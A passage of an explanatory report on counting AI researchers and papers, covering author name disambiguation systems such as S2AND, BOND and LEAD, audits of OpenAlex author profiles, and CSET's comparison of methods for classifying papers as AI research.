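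They did this with an official list of Italian academics. For 615 academics chosen at random, they used details such as name and city to select and merge the right groups of papers, with precision and recall above 96%. The method needs a reliable outside list of the people under study. Italy has one for its professors, but there is none for AI researchers as a whole, many of whom are students or work in companies.

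### How S2AND works

Semantic Scholar is a search engine for research papers run by the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit organisation in Seattle. It too once matched names using handwritten rules. *S2AND* (Subramanian, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement that learns from papers whose authors are already known. The new system works on records, each of which is one author's name on one paper.

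The program first sorts records into blocks by surname and first initial, then compares records only within each block. AI2's engineers had to make the system work for 200 million papers, which form about 20 quadrillion pairs. A block of 1,000 records has only 499,500 pairs. But when a person changes surname, or a publisher misspells it, their papers are split between two blocks, and the program never compares papers in one with papers in the other. Subramanian and colleagues list this among the problems they did not fully solve.

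For each pair of records in a block, the program calculates features, which are numbers that measure how alike the two records are. They cover first and middle names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, venues, years, titles and references. Many are Jaccard overlaps, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one paper has three co-authors and another has four, with two in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

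One less obvious feature is how many people in Semantic Scholar have the name, since a match on a rare name is stronger evidence than a match on a common one. Another comes from SPECTER, a neural network that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on related subjects get similar lists.

A classifier then converts the features into a probability that the same person wrote both papers. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Subramanian and colleagues restricted what it could learn. For example, a longer gap between two papers can never raise the probability that they have the same author, all else being equal.

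They also noticed that the classifier relied too much on the author's name even when it had other evidence, so they trained a second copy without the name features and combined the two. This made the program slightly worse at judging single pairs but better at sorting whole blocks.

Finally, the program uses the probabilities to sort the records into groups, one for each author. It defines the distance between two records as the probability that they have different authors, and the distance between two groups as the average distance over all pairs of records with one in each group. Every record starts in its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than a set threshold.

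### A block of four papers

The steps are easier to follow with a small block. The papers and distances below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Paper | Name printed | Subject | Distance to 1 | Distance to 2 | Distance to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena Novak | Robot grasping | | | |
| 2 | L. Novak | Robot grasping | 0.10 | | |
| 3 | Lukas Novak | Tumour scans | 0.95 | 0.80 | |
| 4 | L. Novak | Surgical robots | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

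Papers 1 and 2 are closest, at 0.10, so the program merges them. Paper 4 is now (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55 from that group but 0.20 from paper 3, so papers 3 and 4 merge next. The distance between the two groups is the average of 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.40, which is about 0.71. That is above the threshold, so the program stops with two authors, each with two papers.

The Leiden system's chain method would have merged all four papers. It joins two groups if any paper in one is close to any paper in the other, and papers 2 and 4 are 0.40 apart. One ambiguous "L. Novak" would have combined Lena with Lukas.

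Now suppose that Lena Novak actually wrote paper 4 after moving into surgical robotics. To score the result, Subramanian and colleagues use B-cubed, a measure that looks at each record in turn:

B-cubed precision = the share of records in its group that have the same true author

B-cubed recall = the share of its true author's records that are in its group

Both shares include the record itself. For paper 1, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, because paper 4 is missing from its group. Its F1 is 0.80. Paper 2 also scores 0.80, paper 3 scores 0.67 and paper 4 scores 0.40. The average, 0.67, is the B-cubed F1 of the whole block. Pairwise scoring gives a lower F1 here, 0.40, because only one of the two pairs that the program put together is correct, and it found only one of the three true pairs.

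Even with this mistake, the program found the right number of people and the right average, two papers per person. But it credited one of Lena's papers to Lukas, so it shows two papers each when Lena wrote three and Lukas wrote one. A dataset can count people accurately and still be misleading about who publishes most.

### Training data and results in 2021

To train the classifier, Subramanian and colleagues combined eight existing collections of labelled records and looked up each paper in Semantic Scholar, so that every collection had the same kinds of information. They found 82% of the records on average, but less than half of those from the physics and mathematics collections. They left out any pair of records if two collections disagreed about whether both had the same author. INSPIRE, the physics collection, supplied far more records than the rest, so the researchers took no more than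 100,000 training pairs from any one collection.

They tested the program on seven of the collections, each time training it on the others. The eighth, Medline, contains only separate pairs, so it can't be used to test how well the program sorts whole blocks. The scores are B-cubed F1.

| Test collection | Contents | Records | Old Semantic Scholar system | S2AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aminer | Mostly Chinese names | 157,448 | 0.533 | 0.710 |
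| ArnetMiner | Ambiguous names, various fields | 7,144 | 0.729 | 0.866 |
| INSPIRE | High-energy physics | 536,564 | 0.743 | 0.936 |
| KISTI | Computer science, from DBLP | 40,383 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| PubMed | Biomedicine | 2,871 | 0.816 | 0.944 |
| QIAN | Earlier collections combined, largely DBLP | 6,542 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| SCAD-zbMATH | Mathematics | 15,181 | 0.795 | 0.963 |
| Average | | | 0.784 | 0.900 |

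The average error fell from 21.6% to 10%, but the results for individual datasets are more informative for studying computer science. S2AND barely improved on the old system for KISTI and did not improve on it for QIAN, probably because computing records were already easy to match. About 97% of KISTI's records have a full first name, compared with 50% of INSPIRE's. The largest gains were in fields with poorer records. Aminer's score also rose considerably, but at 0.710 it remained well below the rest. Its names are mostly Chinese, which makes it more like the difficult cases in a count of AI researchers than a typical computing dataset is.

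Accuracy also varied with the region that a separate program guessed from each person's name. Subramanian and colleagues stress that these guesses are crude, but a gap between the groups is a reason to expect real differences in accuracy between people. Large blocks were harder than small ones, and newer papers were harder than older ones. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difficulty with newer papers mainly to Aminer, where the most recent papers often come from junior authors with few other papers to compare.

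They then removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing SPECTER, affiliations or name frequencies lowered the average score by about 0.02 in each case, and removing co-authors lowered it by 0.017. Replacing average distances with the chain method lowered the score to 0.878. The program did as well with 10,000 training pairs from each collection as with 100,000.

### What Semantic Scholar uses now

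Semantic Scholar still uses S2AND, but the model has changed since the 2021 tests. In November 2025, the documentation for AI2's *S2AND* listed version 1.1 as the model behind the website and its data service. The October 2026 release lists version 1.21 as the current production model. That model uses SPECTER2, a newer version of the network that represents papers, and ignores the papers' reference lists.

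Dropping the references probably does little harm, since removing them in the 2021 experiments lowered the average score only from 0.900 to 0.895. The combined effect of the other changes is harder to judge, so the 2021 score is only a rough guide to the quality of the profiles Semantic Scholar publishes today. Before putting the system into use, the team also added rules to prevent obvious mistakes, such as merging John with James, and trained it on extra records with some information randomly deleted.

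The production software can add new papers without sorting a whole block again. In the method AI2 documented in 2025, it compares each new record with the existing profiles and assigns it to the closest one if the average distance is below the threshold. It groups the remaining records separately. Version 1.21 includes a separate model, which AI2 calls a linker, for matching new records to profiles.

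Adding papers this way takes much less computation, but it doesn't correct the existing profiles. If a profile already combines two people, new papers by either of them can be added to it, making the error larger. As with DBLP, downloads from different dates may contain different profiles, and with Semantic Scholar the model that sorted the papers may have changed too.

### WhoIsWho and the two kinds of error

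Since 2021, researchers have tested new methods on larger collections. *Web-Scale Academic Name Disambiguation* (2023) introduced WhoIsWho, a benchmark with more than 1,000 names, 70,000 authors and a million papers, the largest of the collections its creators compared. It is also unusually difficult because roughly 70 people share each name.

Most systems tested on such benchmarks report pairwise or B-cubed scores. In their October 2026 evaluation protocol, Cappelli and colleagues add two measures that separate lumping from splitting:

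lumping error = the average of (g − 1) / g over all the groups that the program made

splitting error = the average of (p − 1) / p over all the real authors

Here g is the number of people whose papers are in a group, and p is the number of groups that contain a given person's papers. In the Novak block, one group contains one person's papers and the other contains two people's, so the lumping error is (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.25. Lena's papers are in two groups and Lukas's are in one, so the splitting error is also 0.25. Unlike the other scores, these two errors do not depend on how many papers are in the wrong place.

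The protocol also produces a single score, which weights B-cubed F1 at 0.5, pairwise F1 at 0.3 and the two new errors combined at 0.2. Cappelli and colleagues advise looking at B-cubed precision and lumping error before this score, because they consider lumping the worse mistake.

They tried the protocol on an invented set of 35 papers by 12 people who shared five names. One imaginary system made no false merges but split each of four people in two. Another split nobody but made two false merges, each combining two people. Their overall scores were close, at 0.905 for the splitting system and 0.882 for the merging system. B-cubed precision was much further apart, at 1.00 and 0.83, and on that basis the splitting system clearly does better under the protocol.

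For counting researchers, the preference would be reversed, because the lumping system finds 10 of the 12 people while the splitting system finds 16. Cappelli and colleagues accept that some uses call for different priorities, and say that their weights can be changed. Their test shows that the measures behave as intended on a small artificial example, but not which real systems are best.

### Removing abstracts and affiliations: OC-AND

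In *OC-AND*, the same three researchers (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) used the new measures on real papers to test how well a system developed for WhoIsWho works with the less detailed records in an open index. About 78% of the WhoIsWho papers they used have abstracts, and 73% of the entries give affiliations. They replaced this information with records from OpenCitations, a non-profit source of open citation data. The new records have no abstracts or affiliations, but 93% have citation links.

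WhoIsWho does not include DOIs, so the team searched for each paper by title and year in Crossref, the registry where many publishers record their DOIs. The new collection includes about 59% of the papers and keeps the original labels for who wrote each one.

The team then ran BOND, a system from 2024, on both versions. BOND needs no labelled examples. It builds a network of papers, sorts them into provisional authors, uses that result to improve its measure of similarity, and repeats the process. These are its scores for the validation papers, which cover 80 names:

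| Measure | WhoIsWho records | OpenCitations records |
|---|---|---|
| B-cubed precision | 0.859 | 0.865 |
| B-cubed recall | 0.940 | 0.356 |
| B-cubed F1 | 0.898 | 0.504 |
| Lumping error | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Splitting error | 0.135 | 0.787 |

With less information, BOND hardly ever merged different people, but it split most authors' papers into several groups. An author whose papers are in four groups contributes 0.75 to the average splitting error, and one whose papers are in five contributes 0.80. BOND's score of 0.787 is what it would get if it split nearly every author's papers into four or five groups. A headcount based on these results would be several times too high, even though precision had improved slightly.

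Missing abstracts and affiliations are the likely main cause, but the experiment changed other things too. The OpenCitations version covers fewer papers, takes its keywords from titles, and has venue names mixed with serial numbers. Some records also belong to the wrong paper. In a check of 200 difficult cases, the team's procedure accepted 135 DOIs, 22 of them wrong. The team also put the new data into BOND without adjusting BOND for sparse records, so an adjusted version might do better.

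S2AND's score fell by only about 0.02 without affiliations, and by about the same without SPECTER. But Subramanian and colleagues removed one feature at a time and retrained the classifier, so it could rely more on the remaining evidence, whereas BOND lost several kinds of evidence at once.

The team switched off citation links in both runs, so it is unclear how much of the loss those links could recover. S2AND gained little from references, but it had them for only 43% of the Aminer papers and 15% of the mathematics papers. A system that uses citations together with a language model provides more encouraging evidence for using them.

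### LEAD: adding a language model

Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, set out to match people in CercaUniversità, the official register of Italian academics, with their author profiles in Scopus, a commercial index. The two sources share no identifier. A person may have several Scopus profiles or none, so a program has to decide whether even the best candidate is a good enough match.

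LEAD combines a large language model (LLM), which represents the meaning of the text associated with each person, with networks of who has written with whom and which papers cite the same works. The team tested it on 606 hard cases that they had checked by hand, including people with the same name who worked at the same university in closely related fields. LEAD was right in 95.7% of cases, with an F1 of 96.7%. It also needed less computing than a method that relied fully on the LLM.

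The team compared LEAD with four simpler methods. Bibliographic coupling, which looks for papers that cite the same works, was the best method that used only one kind of evidence, and it was also the fastest. So the LLM improved the result, but shared references provided much of the evidence and took little time to compare. OC-AND's citation links are therefore worth trying before concluding that open records contain too little information.

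LEAD's 96.7% cannot be compared with S2AND's 90% because S2AND has to sort every paper in a block without knowing how many people wrote them, while LEAD starts with a register of people and existing Scopus profiles. Even when LEAD makes the right match, the Scopus profile may contain someone else's papers. LEAD is well suited to studying Italian professors, but it could cover AI researchers only where a similar register exists.

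### From a benchmark to a whole index

A program that scores well on one collection can score badly on another. When Subramanian and colleagues trained their program only on mathematics papers, it scored 0.953 on other mathematics papers and 0.487 on Aminer. Training on physics alone gave 0.961 on physics and 0.557 on Aminer. Combining collections helped, and the combined model scored at most 0.016 below the best model trained on a single outside collection. However, these tests used only sets of labelled papers, and a whole index differs from all of them.

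Some of the differences make matching names easier in an index, because the names in WhoIsWho, like the AMINER names in Kim's test of DBLP, are more ambiguous than most. Others make it harder, because an index has gaps in its records, entries that are not really papers, and many more people with each common name. If a program wrongly links one in every 1,000 pairs of papers by different people, a paper compared with 100 papers by namesakes has about a 10% chance of at least one false link. Compared with 5,000, it would have about five false links. Averaging distances over groups prevents many of these links from causing a merge, but the risk still grows with the size of the index.

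The people also differ in how much they have published. The median author in the WhoIsWho papers that Cappelli and colleagues used for validation had 12 papers, while about 60% of Lotka's chemists had only one. Software cannot split an author with one paper into several people, but it can easily attach that paper to someone else. A benchmark full of established researchers gives little indication of how often this happens.

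ORCID iDs can be used to test an entire database, as they were for DBLP. *Orcid-Linked Labeled Data for Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation at Scale* (Kim and Owen-Smith, 2021) uses them to test Author-ity2009, a set of automatically generated author profiles for MEDLINE. The iDs provide far more labelled names than anyone could check by hand, but only for authors who have one.

The most useful test for a study of AI researchers is to check profiles from its own data by hand. A random sample would show whether the headcount and average output are reasonable. The analyst should check the most prolific authors separately, because a random sample of 200 profiles would probably include none of them. OpenAlex author profiles also contain errors and need the same checks.

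## Testing OpenAlex's author profiles against other records

OpenAlex is a free index of research in all fields, run by a non-profit formerly called OurResearch. It held 477 million works early in 2026, according to OpenAlex (2026). It began with the records of Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that Microsoft compiled by software and later closed. Anyone can download all of OpenAlex, which makes it convenient for studying AI research.

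Some studies use OpenAlex's author profiles without correcting them. *Research Method Usage across Academic Ages in Library and Information Science* (2026) treated OpenAlex's author IDs as definitive in distinguishing 53,683 authors, then calculated the length of each author's career. If a profile combines two people, the career will seem to start when the first of them began publishing. By contrast, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, merged several thousand profiles that shared an ORCID iD. It then checked prolific authors with the same name and found another 164 cases where one person's work may have been split across profiles.

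### How OpenAlex identifies authors

OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six kinds of evidence that the software uses: names, shared co-authors, affiliations, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID iDs. The author data come from Crossref, PubMed, ORCID, publishers' websites and the old Microsoft records.

OpenAlex assigns the author ID A9999999999 to papers whose author names are missing, too short or too long to match reliably, or placeholders such as "Unknown Author". It also moves papers to this ID when authors ask it to remove their profiles. An analyst who doesn't exclude the ID will count all these papers as one person's work.

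ORCID iDs have caused errors as well as preventing them. In 2024, OpenAlex used ORCID's records to attach iDs to another 56 million author entries. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told users that these records contained more mistakes than expected. The records also list a person's papers without specifying which author on each paper is that person. In OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), staff estimated that ORCID data are right about 95% of the time and said that earlier versions of the software spread the remaining errors by treating all the data as correct.

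In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAlex split about 3.2 million profiles that contained conflicting ORCID iDs. It had planned to finish rewriting the whole matching system that quarter but did not, and it had yet to merge profiles that wrongly divided one person's work.

### Repeating an older study

In July 2023, OpenAlex introduced a new matching system and replaced every author ID with a new one numbered above 5,000,000,000. Someone repeating a study from before that date cannot look up its authors by ID in the current index, but OpenAlex keeps the old IDs and the papers attached to them as a separate download.

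That download is the right source for checking the original results. To update the study, an analyst would have to find the same papers in the current index, usually by DOI, and use the new profiles. Any change in the number of authors or their average output could then come from the new matching system, even if the papers were the same.

OpenAlex's move to a rewritten system called Walden in November 2025 caused a second disruption. Iremonger (2025), in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors*, reported that only 30% of the author IDs attached to papers had a match in the list of authors, down from 98.9%. Another user replied that Walden had brought back some of the IDs withdrawn in 2023. Meyer (2025), in *Walden snapshot available*, told users that OpenAlex was keeping the last snapshot from the old system available. A study that gives the date of its snapshot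 is therefore much easier to repeat than one that names only OpenAlex.

### Porter's four tests

Simon Porter's *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) is the largest check of these profiles so far. It compares OpenAlex with Dimensions, another index that uses software to assign authors. Porter works for Digital Science, which produces Dimensions. All the results cover journal articles registered with Crossref, as the two indexes stood in October 2026.

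Two of the tests need only public data. One counts the institutions attached to each profile, since hardly anyone works at dozens of institutions in one career. After Porter removed papers that wrongly listed every author at every institution, OpenAlex still had 137,947 profiles with more than 40 institutions, while Dimensions had 4,166.

The other public test starts with people whose ORCID record lists exactly the same papers as their Dimensions profile. Porter treated the number of papers in these matching records as correct and compared it with the number in the person's OpenAlex profile. Lumping people together can only add papers to a profile, so an index that often does this should have more profiles with too many papers than with too few. Of 176,699 OpenAlex profiles, 39.2% had too many papers and 23.3% had too few. Porter then used people whose ORCID and OpenAlex records matched to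 test 80,256 Dimensions profiles, of which 12.9% had too many papers and 9.9% had too few.

For the remaining tests, Porter used the public staff pages of 30 institutions, mostly universities, that keep their publication records in a program called Symplectic Elements. Researchers or their colleagues confirm which papers each researcher wrote. Porter matched these researchers to their profiles in each index and checked whether the papers listed there were among the confirmed ones.

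| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers attributed to the researchers | 7,121,642 | 5,648,698 |
| Institution confirms the attribution | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Institution has the paper but has not linked it to the researcher | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Institution has no record of the paper | 46.6% | 26.7% |
| Researchers with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |

(A paper counts once for each researcher to whom the index attributes it.)

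The fourth test counts how many researchers would be left if an institution accepted only profiles with at least half their papers confirmed. OpenAlex had fewer such profiles than Dimensions at all 30 institutions. At the median institution, it had 89 for every 100 in Dimensions.

Porter also found that OpenAlex often starts a new profile when an established researcher publishes again. In the year to September 2026, Dimensions added 189,718 papers to profiles with a reliable history. OpenAlex attributed 79% of them to the same researcher. Most of the others were under profiles OpenAlex had created since November 2025, nearly all of which had three papers or fewer. In the reverse comparison, Dimensions agreed with OpenAlex on 96% of new papers. A count of first-time authors in 2026 based on new OpenAlex profiles would therefore include some established researchers.

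### The estimate of review work

Porter converted these results into the time that an institution's staff would need to bring its records into line with each index. Confirming a correct paper takes 15 seconds in this model, and entering a missing one by hand takes three minutes. The time for an unconfirmed paper depends on the rest of the profile:

seconds per unconfirmed paper = 35 + (1 − r) × (300 − 35)

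where r is the share of the profile's papers that the institution has confirmed. If r is 0.8, the paper is probably a genuine one that nobody has recorded yet, and checking it takes 88 seconds. If r is 0.2, it probably belongs to someone else, and checking it takes 247 seconds.

With profiles below the 50% threshold removed, the 30 institutions would need 15,410 person-days to work through OpenAlex's existing records, 1.5 times the 10,159 needed for Dimensions. Without that filter, the ratio is 2.4. These totals are very uncertain because Porter borrowed most of the time estimates from related tasks, such as cataloguing books and screening abstracts, and nobody has measured how long it takes to investigate a doubtful paper. However, OpenAlex needed more work under every set of times Porter tried.

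The estimate is mainly useful to universities choosing a source for their own records, since it includes the work of entering papers that the index missed. The rates of lumping and splitting are more relevant to someone counting AI researchers.

### Papers that the institutions had not confirmed

OpenAlex's 50.4% is not its precision, because a paper missing from an institution's records may still be credited to the right person. The researcher may never have added it to the institution's system. Some papers were also too new to be there, because Porter last collected the institutions' records in May 2026, but these make up only about 2% of OpenAlex's unconfirmed papers and 6% of Dimensions'.

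Someone would have to check a sample of the unconfirmed papers by hand to separate errors from gaps. Porter says this check is needed before anyone relies on the results. Until then, the share of OpenAlex's attributions that are wrong could be far below 46.6%.

Gaps in the institutions' records affect both indexes, so they do not readily explain why OpenAlex did worse. Wider coverage does not readily explain it either, because Dimensions contains 99.7% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to these researchers. But OpenAlex may have correctly attributed some papers that Dimensions left unassigned, and the comparison would count those papers against OpenAlex if the institution had not recorded them.

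### Whether Dimensions fed the benchmark

Digital Science also owns Symplectic Elements, the source of the institutions' records. Elements searches outside databases for papers that may belong to each researcher and suggests them for confirmation. Symplectic's *Which data sources are available in Elements?* lists Dimensions for eligible customers but not OpenAlex. So at some institutions, Dimensions probably helped supply the records that Porter used to test it.

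This could favour Dimensions in two ways. A researcher is more likely to confirm a paper that the program suggests than to add one from memory, so correct papers in Dimensions have a better chance of being in the benchmark. Researchers can also set Elements to automatically accept everything under their Dimensions ID. If that profile includes a namesake's papers, those papers enter the institution's records unchecked, and the test counts them as confirmed.

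Porter discloses both problems and Digital Science's interest in the result. He argues that the effect is limited because Elements can also find many journal articles through free sources. He recommends repeating the comparison at institutions that do not license Dimensions, but he did not know which ones those were. Elsewhere, he defends the results by saying that neither index produced the institutions' records, which is too strong if some of the records came from Dimensions. Digital Science is promoting the study alongside a coming update to Dimensions' author profiles in a webinar called *Who wrote what?*.

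The ORCID test has a similar weakness. Dimensions uses ORCID's records to improve its profiles. OpenAlex uses only the iDs attached to individual papers, according to Porter's reading of its current code. Dimensions should therefore agree with ORCID more often than OpenAlex does, even if it is no better at identifying authors who have no iD.

The count of institutions per profile avoids both problems. The limit of 40 is arbitrary, but that choice is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 to one. The gap is good evidence that OpenAlex has many more badly lumped profiles than Dimensions. How much the two differ in ordinary profiles is less certain.

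Porter's results may also not apply to AI. They exclude conference papers, and 28 of the 30 institutions are in mainly English-speaking research systems, so the benchmark provides little information about authors in China.

### Zhao and Chen's test in three regions

*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025), an earlier study, does cover China. It sampled 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. All were corresponding authors (the people named as the contact for a paper) in highly ranked journals between 2019 and 2023. Each region's sample had 100 people from every combination of three disciplines and three levels of output.

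Zhao and Chen started from email addresses to decide who had written each paper. When one name had two or three addresses that they could not match by institution, an LLM searched the web and judged whether the addresses belonged to the same person. Zhao and Chen then compared each scholar's papers with those under the matching IDs in OpenAlex and Web of Science.

In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans had more than one profile. Zhao and Chen describe precision as "not high" in any region, but show the results only in charts. They report recall above 90% in information and electronics, the discipline closest to AI, and lower recall in the other two disciplines.

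That recall figure probably overstates how well OpenAlex assigns papers to authors. Zhao and Chen found at least one match for 657 of the 900 Chinese scholars when they used the papers listed on each scholar's profile, and for 851 when they counted any of the scholar's papers that OpenAlex contained. The second method measures whether OpenAlex contains a paper rather than whether it lists the paper under the right author. Zhao and Chen preferred it because OpenAlex sometimes leaves a paper off its author's profile, but a test of author profiles should detect such omissions.

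The benchmark also leaves out many of the hardest cases. Before sampling, Zhao and Chen dropped every name with more than three email addresses, which would exclude a name like Wei Wang. They also dropped addresses for which the LLM's search found nothing. They do not report how often the LLM was wrong, so some apparent errors in the indexes may be errors in the benchmark.

Comparing the regions is even harder. The names that needed the LLM yielded 523 Chinese scholars, 241 Americans and 269 Europeans, and Zhao and Chen filled most of the remaining places with people whose names had a single email address. The Chinese sample therefore contained more ambiguous names than the other two. That may reflect a real difference between the populations, but Zhao and Chen did not design the samples to measure its size.

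The results for Web of Science are also puzzling. Forty IDs covered more than one of the Chinese scholars, compared with five for the Americans, as one would expect because more people share names in China. But the figure for Europe was 171, which Zhao and Chen do not explain. They also report 104 European scholars with several IDs in their text, but the numbers in their table add up to 112. The study is useful evidence that OpenAlex's profiles have problems in all three regions, but I would not use its figures to correct a count.

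### An author with 19,030 publications

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how these errors can enter a study of AI. It compares five subfields using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The list of papers came from DBLP, and the authors and citations came from OpenAlex.

One measure Li and colleagues used was the h-index, the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each. Li and colleagues call this author productivity, but it combines output with influence and doesn't account for time or resources.

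The median h-index was about 10 in all five subfields. But Li and colleagues noticed that OpenAlex's profile for Xiaohong Chen had an h-index of 254 and 19,030 publications, or 1.3 a day over a 40-year career. The profile also had an odd mixture of names and employers.

The h-index of a combined profile cannot be higher than the sum of the original h-indices. Two people with an h-index of 10 each would have a combined h-index between 10 and 20, depending on how their citations are distributed. At least 26 such people would be needed to reach 254, although a few highly cited researchers could be enough.

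Li and colleagues argue that errors like this had a limited effect on their results. Of the 111,329 authors in their sample, over 88% had an h-index of 29 or less, and only 0.31% were above 100. They are probably right that the extreme profiles had little effect on the median, since removing all of the about 345 authors above 100 would barely change it.

But a profile with a low h-index can still be wrong. A profile that combines two typical authors, or contains only half of a successful researcher's papers, still looks typical. The share of very high h-indexes is therefore a poor measure of how common errors are.

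A small number of bad profiles can also contain a large share of the papers. Porter set aside researchers if two of their supposed profiles appeared on the same paper, which means at least one of those profiles must belong to someone else. These researchers were 2.1% of those with possible OpenAlex matches but had 13% of the attributed papers, averaging 647 each compared with 91 for everyone else.

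This matters because several of Li and colleagues' other measures use only the most prolific authors. They used the top 1,000 in each subfield to measure how tightly authors cluster into groups, and the top 3,000 to measure how often authors change collaborators or topics. Lumping pushes profiles towards the top of such lists. A profile that combines a vision researcher with a language researcher may also appear to change topic whenever one of them publishes more than the other.

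Clustering fell in all five subfields between 2000–2004 and 2020–2024, which Li and colleagues interpret as a move from closed teams to more open collaboration. Lumping could have contributed to the fall. Fegley and Torvik found that lumping caused by cruder name matching made networks look much less clustered, and the problem could have grown as more people with the same names entered the field. Li and colleagues did not repeat their analysis without the suspect profiles, so their claim that the effect is limited is reasonable for the median h-index but untested for the measures based on prolific authors.

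### Why errors in common names do not cancel out

Lumping mostly affects people with common names, and naming traditions differ between countries, so it can distort some countries' figures more than others'. If errors were equally likely for every author, they would distort the figures for two large countries by about the same amount, and a comparison could still be fair. Chinese names are particularly prone to lumping because names written with different characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, and many have only two characters, which leaves less to tell them apart.

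Suppose two countries each have 1,000 researchers, and each researcher has written five papers alone. In country A, software merges 200 of the researchers into profiles that each combine four people. In country B, it merges only 20 this way.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Real researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profiles | 850 | 985 |
| Real papers per researcher | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Papers per profile | 5.9 | 5.1 |

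Country A seems to have 14% fewer researchers than country B, and each of A's researchers seems to publish 16% more. The percentages would be the same with 100 times as many researchers in both countries, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not this bias. The larger sample may also make analysts more confident in the wrong answer.

Splitting has the opposite effect, but it also varies with naming traditions, so the two errors could cancel out in one country's headcount and not in another's.

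Counts of a country's papers are safer because they depend on affiliations and don't require identifying the authors. Headcounts, papers per author, h-indexes and studies of migration all depend on the profiles. In a migration study, a profile that combines someone in Beijing with someone in Boston can look like one person who moved.

Deleting suspect profiles does not remove the bias, because it excludes more people from countries where names are often shared. It is better to do the hand checks separately for each country and estimate lumping and splitting separately. The analyst can then see whether these errors alone could explain a difference between two countries.

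## Deciding which papers are about AI or AI safety: the CSET classifiers

A count of papers avoids the errors in author profiles, but it depends on which papers the analyst classifies as AI research. A radiologist who uses a neural network to read scans may publish in a medical journal without mentioning AI in the title. Some totals include such work and others leave it out, which is one reason published totals for 2024 range from 60,000 papers to more than 900,000.

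Analysts usually identify AI papers by taking every paper from a list of venues, searching for keywords, relying on the topic labels in an index, or training a classifier on papers that people have already labelled. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group in Washington, compared these methods in *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023). The researchers applied the last three to 72.6 million publications since 2010, which CSET had merged from six sources, and checked the results against a list of venues.

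### Venues, keywords and topic labels

A list of venues is the easiest method to apply. The CSET team chose 13 leading conferences and found 88,305 papers from them. Their broader methods found up to 2.7 million AI papers in the whole collection, and the conferences cover about 3% of that total. A venue list also includes papers on other subjects. For example, the World Wide Web conference is one of the 13, and it published a 2013 paper that measured trade on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

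For the keyword search, CSET used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that its staff chose in 2019 and 2020. Some are loose, such as "hierarchical model", which is also a common term in statistics. The list also becomes outdated quickly. It includes "support vector machine" and "generative adversarial network" but not "large language model", so a paper on language models counts only if its title or abstract contains another listed term, such as "natural language processing". A fixed list can make AI research seem to slow down when researchers have only changed their vocabulary.

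Topic labels come from software that scores each paper against a set of fields. The system CSET tested compares the paper's text with a description of each field drawn from Wikipedia articles and the academic works they cite. CSET counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. Labels make it easy to find applications of AI, since an analyst can search for papers labeled both AI and biology.

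The AI Index also labels papers by topic, using the CSO Classifier. This software matches titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 computer science topics, partly by exact wording and partly by meaning. One paper can have several labels, so a topic's share of labels can differ from its share of papers. Machine learning was the most common topic in 2024, with 195,890 papers in Stanford HAI's chart, or 76% of that year's AI publications. Stanford HAI gives the figure as 37%, which is machine learning's share of all the topic labels in the chart.

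### Training a classifier on arXiv

Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose one or more subject categories, and volunteer moderators check their choices. CSET treated six of the 40 computer science categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. It used papers in any of the six as examples of AI research and all other papers as counterexamples. With these it trained a version of SPECTER, the network that Semantic Scholar also used to compare papers, to recognise AI papers from their text.

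The classifier learns what arXiv's authors and moderators consider AI, so nobody has to write a definition, and CSET can retrain the classifier as the field changes. The drawback is that the definition can shift without anyone deciding to change it. If more statisticians start filing their papers under machine learning, a retrained classifier will classify more papers as AI even if the statisticians' work has not changed.

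Schoeberl and colleagues held out 234,353 arXiv papers for testing. Here precision is the share of selected papers that are about AI, according to their arXiv categories, and recall is the share of AI papers that the method selects. The team also tested a citation-based method, which sorts papers into clusters and accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole.

| Method | Papers selected from the full collection | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Share of conference papers found |
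|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2,489,773 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Topic labels | 2,719,355 | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 1,733,379 | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| arXiv classifier | 2,711,210 | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The classifier did best, but it had an advantage in the tests. It was trained on the same kind of labels that the arXiv test used, and its training data included many of the conference papers. However, some of the conference papers it missed, such as the Silk Road study and a paper on optimisation in networks, were not obviously about AI. The keyword and topic-label results are harder to defend, since both methods missed at least half the papers from the field's leading conferences.

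The totals for topic labels and the classifier differ by 0.3%, but only 56% of the papers that each selected were also selected by the other. Together, the four methods selected five million different papers, and all four agreed on about 595,000 of them. Two analysts can therefore report nearly the same number of AI papers while describing quite different people and topics.

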